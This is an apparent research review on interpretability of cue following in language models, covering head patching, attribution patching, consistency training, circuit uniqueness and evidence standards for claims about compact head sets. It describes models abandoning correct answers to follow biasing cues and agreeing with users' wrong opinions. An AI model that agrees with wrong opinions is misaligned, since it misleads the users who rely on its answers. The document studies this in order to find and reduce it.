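The random averages hide how much individual sets vary, because the researchers drew a new random set for every flip in the four models in the table. The highest average in any series of draws was 8% for 8 heads and 11% for 16, but a single set could score higher. In Gemma-2-2B, they tested 30 fixed random sets on the selection flips, and the average was 4% but the best set reached 29%. Calculating a permutation p-value would require scoring fixed sets on all the test flips. The gap in Llama is so wide that this hardly matters, but for Qwen-2.5-14B it would be useful to know how close the best random set comes to 44%.

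In most models, no single head was necessary for cue following. The researchers mean-ablated 40 to 50 heads one at a time, and in four of five models the most effective head lowered cue following by at most 1 point more than a random head. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, ablating head 18.19 lowered cue following from 58% to 48%, but also lowered accuracy without a cue from 100% to 83%.

### Readers and writers

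The study divides heads into readers and writers according to where they attend from the last token. A reader's strongest attention falls most often on the letter of the cued option. A writer reverses many flips when patched, but its strongest attention usually falls elsewhere. In Llama, the readers include head 18.28 and the main writer is head 17.24.

There is only weak evidence that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers, as their names suggest. Most of the readers listed for Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B reverse almost no flips on their own. One test used the Llama base model, which followed cues after eight turns of ordinary chat. Patching three writers reversed 48% of flips, while patching three readers reversed 2%.

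A head may also attend to the cued letter because the model is about to choose it. In two other models, the reader heads attended most strongly to a given wrong letter in 22–47% of the uncued questions that the model answered with that letter, and in 4% of the uncued questions that it answered correctly.

The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when the researchers also held the writers at their cued outputs. Patching three random heads from the same band reversed 10 flips, but only 3 with the writers held fixed. The writers therefore pass on signals from many heads, not just the readers.

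### Leaving out one type of cue

A set of eight heads selected on all four cue types might contain two heads specific to each type. To rule this out, the researchers ranked heads on three types and patched the top eight on flips caused by the fourth.

| Cue type left out of the ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Prior commitment | 98% | 60% |
| Distractor fact | 81% | 69% |
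| Wrong few-shot example | 93% | 69% |

Random sets of heads averaged 1–6%. In Llama, heads 15.8 and 17.24 were the top two in every fold, and the top three heads in Gemma-2-9B also stayed the same. These results are good evidence that the cue types share heads in these two models. However, the test flips are not entirely new, because a test flip can share its question with a discovery flip under another cue. Each figure is also based on 32 to 40 flips, which gives a standard error of up to 8 points, so the differences between cue types are uncertain.

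The transfer protocol also involves comparing each figure with the recovery of heads ranked on the left-out type itself, which the study does not report. The researchers had planned a similar comparison, with the heads ranked on all four types, but did not store the recovery for each type. Dividing each figure by the corresponding pooled recovery (92% or 69%) gives ratios between 0.87 and 1.09, which is rough evidence that leaving out a cue type when ranking heads reduces recovery only slightly.

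The effect is much more spread out in Qwen-2.5-14B. The researchers ranked its heads on only two cue types but tested them on all four, which could explain part of the low recovery. However, leaving out one type did little harm in the other models, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The model may also have redundant heads, which a ranking by single-head patches would miss.

The same heads also influenced cue-following in a closely related model. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, it followed cues in chat format. Intervening on the eight heads found in the instruction-tuned model reversed 54–73% of the fine-tuned base model's flips, compared with at most 3% for random heads from a similar range of layers.

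### Where attribution patching would fit

Attribution patching would replace step 2. The researcher would compute the gradient on the cued run, which receives the patch. The metric would be the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the cued letter. The researcher would average each head's score at the last token over the discovery flips, then patch the top 30 or so heads directly before step 3.

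The share of flips reversed cannot be the metric for this step, because a small change in a head's output almost never changes the chosen letter and the gradient would be zero. Using a logit difference instead could change the ranking of the heads, but the top ones do not seem to depend on the metric. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) patched heads on questions with persuasive passages and scored each head by the probability of the correct option. Their main heads were 17.24 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of the Llama model above, and 18.19 in OLMo-2-7B, the same two that *Many Biases, One Circuit* found.

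Attribution patching would save little time here. Patching 416 heads separately takes 416 runs per flip, but a patch at the last token cannot change earlier positions, so the researcher can store the keys and values of the earlier tokens and recompute only the last one. On a 300-token prompt, all 416 patches then need about as much arithmetic as one or two forward passes, which is less than a backward pass. Attribution patching would be more useful for scoring heads at the answer-option tokens, where Sun and colleagues located the signal that redirects head 17.24.

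Their results also suggest that the estimate might fail for the earlier heads that affect where head 17.24 attends. They found that head 17.24 copies whichever option it attends to, and that its output jumps from one option to another when persuasion succeeds. If its attention is saturated in the cued run, the gradient will underestimate the effect of those earlier heads, as it can for the S-inhibition heads in IOI. The estimate for head 17.24 itself should be more accurate.

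Direct comparisons on similar behaviour are encouraging. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked heads by how much their outputs changed when a user's opinion was wrong instead of right. Attribution patching and single-head patching both reproduced this ranking in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In models with 32 billion parameters or more, Pandey patched the chosen heads only as a set.

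### Cue heads or answer heads

The donor in these experiments is a run in which the model answers correctly. Patching a head that carries the letter the model chose, whatever the reason it chose it, would therefore reverse flips. Head 17.24 is an obvious candidate for such a head.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used an extra prompt to separate the two roles. One prompt included a user's wrong opinion. The extra prompt had no opinion, but swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model's chosen letter changes in both cases, but when the letters are swapped, it changes because the model is still tracking the right answer. They then patched each head's output from the plain prompt into both of the other prompts.

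In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects on the two prompts (a correlation of 0.85), so they appear to retrieve answers in general. Some earlier heads had a large effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Ablating a few of these removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely changed accuracy on plain prompts.

If we go only by layer, head 17.24 belongs with the answer-retrieval heads and head 15.8 with the heads that carry the opinion. So although the 92% recovery in Llama shows that the cue's effect passes through the eight heads, some of them probably help to select answers even without a cue.

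This distinction may also explain an apparent disagreement about free-form answers. Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects were the same for multiple-choice and free-form questions. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, however, patching the selected heads reversed only 4 of 56 free-form flips in Llama, one more than the best random set. In Gemma-2-2B it reversed 15.6%, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random sets. A set selected on letter answers may include heads that matter mainly for choosing letters. The measurements also differ, and a head can consistently affect the logit difference without reversing many answers.

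### The same heads after consistency training

In a follow-up, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used the heads to examine consistency training, a remedy that teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. They compared four versions, which match the model's written answers (BCT), its residual-stream activations (ACT), its attention patterns (AttCT), or how often it chooses the cued letter (RMCT). All four used suggested-answer cues in training.

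They fixed the set of heads before training. The heads were 13.2, 13.6, 14.2, 15.7, 16.4, 17.3 and 18.6 in Gemma-2-2B, and 15.8, 17.24 and 18.28 in Llama-3.1-8B. After training, they patched these heads on the remaining flips across six cue types and compared the result with three layer-matched random sets of heads.

| Model and training | Follows the trained cue | Remaining flips reversed | Best random set |
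|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 49% | 82% | 7% |
| Gemma, BCT | 12% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 26% | 86% | 7% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9% | 91% | 12% |
| Llama, none | 56% | 65% | 7% |
| Llama, BCT | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama, ACT | 24% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 27% | 69% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 4% | 81% | 7% |

Every method reduced cue following, but the same heads still accounted for most of the remaining errors. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that recovery for Llama would stay above 80% of its original level and be at least three times that of the best random set, and both predictions held. Three random sets are too few for a significant p-value, but recovery with the selected heads was more than seven times that of the best random set in every row.

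The remaining flips are the ones that training failed to fix, and most involve cue types it did not cover, so it is not very surprising that they still depend on the same heads. On the trained cue alone, patching reversed 88–97% of the remaining flips in Gemma and 72–85% in Llama, although Llama had only five such flips left after RMCT.

To find where training had its effect, the researchers copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the one containing the selected heads reproduced 49–73% of the improvement. Copying the block with the heads reproduced 11–38%, and copying the later layers reproduced at most 8%. These two methods therefore seem to weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the heads. RMCT also changes other weights, so this test cannot show where its effect arises.

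The training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones, so the models did not learn when to follow a cue. The improvement also usually weakened when the cue came after the answer options instead of before the question. In Gemma, ACT removed 92% of wrong-cue following when the cue was in the trained position, but only 9% when it was at the end of the prompt.

A measurement problem in this study would also affect attribution patching. Llama often starts its answer with a single token that combines an opening bracket and the letter. An early scoring method ignored these tokens and disagreed with the written answer on up to 20% of prompts. Taking the gradient from the bare letter's logit could rank heads by their effect on a token the model does not use.

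### Which checks the studies ran

| Check | *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flips for ranking and testing | Yes, with some overlap in Llama | Heads fixed before training |
| Set size chosen on validation data | No, reports 8 and 16 | No, uses 7 and 3 fixed heads |
| Random heads | Yes | Yes |
| Layer-matched random heads | Similar layer range in some tests | Three sets |
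| Heads matched by size of activation change | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mismatched donors or swapped letters | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cue type left out of the ranking | Yes, in two models | No new ranking |
| Effect of the whole set on unrelated tasks | Not reported | Not reported |

The easiest check to add would be to patch the heads with their outputs from the uncued run of a different question, since the researchers already compute these activations. The correct letter for this mismatched donor question would differ from both the cued letter and the recipient question's correct letter. If the model then gave the donor's letter, the heads would be carrying a finished answer. If it returned to the recipient's correct letter, removing the cue's signal would be enough to explain the recovery.

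## What a small head set does not show about compactness

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, patching eight of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together reversed 92% of the cue-induced errors. But the patch left most of the model running, and nobody has shown that patching a different eight heads would fail to reverse the errors. The result therefore doesn't show that less than 1% of the heads carry the behaviour.

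### What a head count leaves out

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) looked for small head sets in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 A's and a request to answer "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct. The "count effect" is the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of B's rises from 50 to 150. For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, Li and colleagues searched for a set of up to 12 heads that passed two tests at the final token. Ablating the heads had to shrink the count effect, and patching in their average outputs from the other condition had to reproduce it.

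| Order of the symbols | Count effect | Heads selected | Share removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 0.239 | 1 | 91% |
| All C's first | 1.965 | 12 | 66% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 92% |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 87% |

The number of heads is a poor summary of these results. One head is enough when the B's come first, but the count effect there is so small that ablating the head removes only about 0.22 from the logit difference. Ablating the twelve heads for the opposite order removes a smaller share of a larger effect, about 1.29.

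These interventions act only on the final token. With 384 heads and more than 250 tokens, the model computes over 96,000 head outputs per prompt, and the experiment changes between 1 and 12 of them. The other heads, all 24 MLPs and every earlier position still compute as usual. Li and colleagues therefore write that recovery is "not proof that the selected heads form a sufficient subnetwork". When they intervened on the same heads at the positions of the symbols instead, the count effect fell by at most 6%, so any processing of the symbols at those positions must happen mostly in other components.

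The choice of prompts hides part of the mechanism too. If $\bar{y}_b$ is the average logit difference with $b$ B's, the count effect is

$$\Delta = \bar{y}_{150} - \bar{y}_{50}$$

Suppose a head adds 2 to the preference for "various" regardless of the symbols. Ablating it lowers both averages by 2, so $\Delta$ doesn't change. A head that reads the request could therefore be essential to the answer and still score zero.

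Researchers use contrasting prompts to cancel what the prompts share, and someone who only wants to know which heads pass the count on to the answer has no reason to disable the MLPs, so neither omission is a flaw in the experiment. The claim has to name the difference between the prompts that the heads carry and the position of the patch. Claiming that the heads are enough without the others requires ablating every other head, and even that test usually leaves the MLPs running.

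### Two accurate circuits with few shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for circuits that do the same task with different parts. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and defined a circuit as a set of edges that still does the task when every other edge carries zero. Their search has three steps:

1. Train a mask that keeps as few edges as possible while the model still does the task.
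2. Train a new mask in the same way, with an added penalty for reusing edges from the circuit already found.
3. Repeat to collect more circuits.

On IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they share only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges. On eight other benchmarks, the paired circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.05 and 0.11, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

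The penalty increases the differences, but they also occur without it. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had an index of 0.185 on IOI. ACDC found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it visited heads within a layer. Edge attribution patching found different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation, so a task has no single mechanism. Some of their results suggest more sharing than the low overlap implies. Twenty IOI circuits had only 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one, but those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. When the researchers excluded three of the 11, the search could no longer find a circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task, though it still found accurate circuits for each of IOI's two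 name orders separately.

The second circuit also does not compensate for the loss of the first. Removing the first circuit's edges leaves 93% of the second circuit and the rest of the model in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance.

The three banned edges form a circuit of their own, running from the token encodings to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. This circuit contains a single attention head and gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. However, 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it normally lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, the head probably attends equally to every token and lowers each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. If that is right, the circuit reaches the answer by a shortcut that the intact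 model does not use.

Accuracy is a loose criterion, because a circuit only has to score the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also ran an existing method, Edge Pruning, with two training objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when the circuits only had to give the right answer on IOI, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. They attribute the higher figure to the broader objective. It also suggests that fewer circuits qualify when they must reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

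They also offer a mathematical argument that alternatives should be common. Suppose the contributions of edges simply add up. A circuit's effect on a set of prompts is then a list of numbers, and if the researcher rounds each number to a grid, the list can take at most $K$ values. With $E$ edges in the model and $s$ in a circuit, two circuits must have nearly the same effect whenever

$$\binom{E}{s} > K$$

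because there are more circuits than values. But $K$ grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The simplified graph in the proof has 156 edges for GPT-2 small, which gives at most $2^{156}$ circuits. With 1,000 prompts and only two grid values per prompt, $K$ is already $2^{1000}$, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. It also shows only that the two circuits match each other. That they match the full model is a further assumption.

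The result for edges does not directly apply to heads. The two IOI circuits keep less than 4% of the edges but 68% and 73% of the components, and the Jaccard index for components is 0.64, so they are not two small, separate sets of heads. Zheng and Shi's second set of 80 heads is better evidence about heads, because it came close to full repair without any of the first 80.

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many valid ways to carry out the task, and do not conclude that circuits are meaningless. On this view, "the IOI circuit" should be called "a circuit that does IOI when all other edges are zero", which describes how the researchers tested it and allows for other circuits.

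Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. These edges alone worked almost as well as a whole circuit on their copying task, and again in all five models in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement. For heads, a researcher can repeat the search on resampled prompts, then run it again with the selected heads excluded. If the search without those heads finds a set that works equally well, the original set is not unique.

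### How ties can create overlap

Studies often support claims about shared or stable heads by comparing two top-10 lists. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that this comparison can be fragile. They trained transformers with 8 layers of 128 heads to choose the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

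For each model, Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit, counted its connections through each head, and listed the ten heads with the most. Many heads had the same count, and the software at first broke these ties by the order in which it listed the heads. Sheng and Fu then kept the same circuits and counts but broke the ties at random.

| How ties are broken | Jaccard index, proofs both models solved | Jaccard index, near misses |
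|---|---|---|
| Order in the list | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| At random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

An index of 0.666 corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten, and 0.028 to about half a head on average. The way ties are broken can produce such a gap. Suppose two models each have three clear leaders, with none in common, and the same 200 heads tie for fourth place in both. Breaking ties by list order fills the other seven places in both lists with the same heads, giving a Jaccard index of 7/13, or 0.54. With random tie-breaking, the lists would share only about a quarter of a head on average.

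Even the random figure needs a baseline. If a researcher draws two sets of ten heads at random from 1,024, each head in the first set has a 10 in 1,024 chance of being in the second. The expected number of shared heads is

$$10 \times \frac{10}{1024} \approx 0.098$$

By chance, the sets would share no heads about 91% of the time and exactly one about 9% of the time. One shared head gives an index of 1/19, or 0.053, so the chance average is about 0.005. The overlap with random ties is close to zero, but still roughly five times that average.

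Other definitions of chance give very different baselines. Sheng and Fu got 0.199 by drawing only from the 31 heads that appeared in at least one list for a solved proof, and 0.250 by favouring heads with many connections. Those lists used the original tie rule, so the 0.199 baseline partly has the same problem.

When Sheng and Fu ranked the heads by the measured effect of ablating or patching them, the average index was 0.00585, close to chance and equivalent to one shared head on just one of the nine tasks. The connection counts also only weakly predicted which heads mattered. Of 90 selections, ten for each task, between 31 and 46 were among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects, compared with about 9 expected from random selection.

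The near-zero overlap does not show that the two models solve the proofs differently. Heads in a layer have no natural order, so there is generally no reason to expect heads with the same number in two separately trained models to play the same role. Comparing head numbers makes more sense for two tasks in one model, or for a model before and after fine-tuning.

Ties in the ranking can also distort those comparisons. Attribution scores are continuous and rarely tie, but *Many Biases, One Circuit* ranked heads by how many errors each reversed. These counts are whole numbers, so some heads near the cut-off may have tied. A researcher can break such ties at random many times and report the average result alongside the chance baseline.

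### Heads with several roles

HeadVis, a tool Anthropic released in May 2026, shows where an attention head attends across ordinary text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to examine heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including some that earlier work had linked to a particular task.

One of these heads helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also has two other roles. In long words that the model splits into tokens, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret". In years, it attends from the last three digits to the initial "1", but it does so strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The three roles form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Ablating this head to study line width could therefore also affect how the model processes years and long words.

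Another head's label was too narrow. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think it has one broader role, finding and copying content that the model has marked as relevant. They call this their best guess because it is based on a handful of examples. The heads that follow biasing cues may have a similarly broad role.

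A third head seems to attend to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A head set containing only the later head would leave out the head that supplied its information.

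Conversely, Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads and can be understood only by looking at those heads together, though they have no confirmed example in a real language model. If they are right, the number of heads would not match the number of separate mechanisms.

A patching result can still be valid when a head has several roles. If both prompts contain the same split words and years, copying the head's output mostly transfers its role in the task under study. Extra roles are more of a problem for zero ablation, which removes all of them at once, and for names such as "line-width head", which describe only one role. The evidence from HeadVis comes mostly from attention weights and internal features rather than from effects on the model's answers. Luger and colleagues chose the heads as case studies, so the sample does not show how common multiple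 roles are.

### What a compact set is still good for

Researchers can use a small set of heads to predict where to intervene on a task they did not use in the search. Li and colleagues chose eight heads of Pythia-410M using only symbolic prompts with yes/no answers. They then ablated these heads on a reading task, in which the model reads 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answers whether more of them support one state than the other. Before ablation, the model was right 77.2% of the time.

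| Heads ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Eight chosen on reading prompts | 15.2 |
| Eight chosen on symbolic prompts | 8.2 |
| Eight random heads, layer-matched | 0.8 |

The symbolic heads did about ten times as much damage as the random ones. In a later version with more topics and wordings, accuracy fell by 4.9 points in GPT-2, 7.4 in Pythia-410M and 8.6 in Pythia-1B. The heads were chosen separately for each model.

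It is less clear whether these heads weigh the evidence or just help to produce "yes" and "no", the answers in both tasks. Other results suggest that the answer words matter. Ablating heads chosen for "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Ablating heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%.

A short list is useful even with this uncertainty, because tracing what each head reads and writes is manageable for eight heads but not for 1,024. A fixed list also gives researchers a prediction that the next experiment can refute.

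### Wordings and the evidence they need

Li and colleagues note that "compactness is neither uniqueness nor global minimality". Global minimality is especially hard to establish because there are about $2 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose seven heads from 1,024, too many to test them all and show that none does as well as a given set of eight. Dropping each of the eight heads in turn shows only whether that set contains an unnecessary head.

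The table uses a model with 1,024 heads and a set of eight.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Patching these eight heads at the last token restores 80% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt." | Joint patching on test prompts |
| "They restore more than other heads at the same depth." | The same patch with many layer-matched random sets |
| "A few heads account for most of the difference." | A curve of recovery against set size, with the size fixed on validation prompts |
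| "The model relies on these eight heads as a group." | Joint ablation on test prompts, with the same controls |
| "These eight heads are enough without the other 1,016." | Ablation of all the other heads at every position, with a note on whether the MLPs stay on |
| "No head in the set is redundant." | A clear loss of recovery when the researcher drops any one of the eight |
| "We found no other set that works as well." | Repeated searches that exclude or penalise the selected heads |
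| "Two tasks use the same heads." | Overlap within one model, with the tie rule and chance baseline, and a test of each task's heads on the other task |
| "These heads are specific to this behaviour." | Little effect on unrelated tasks, and a survey of what the heads do on ordinary text |
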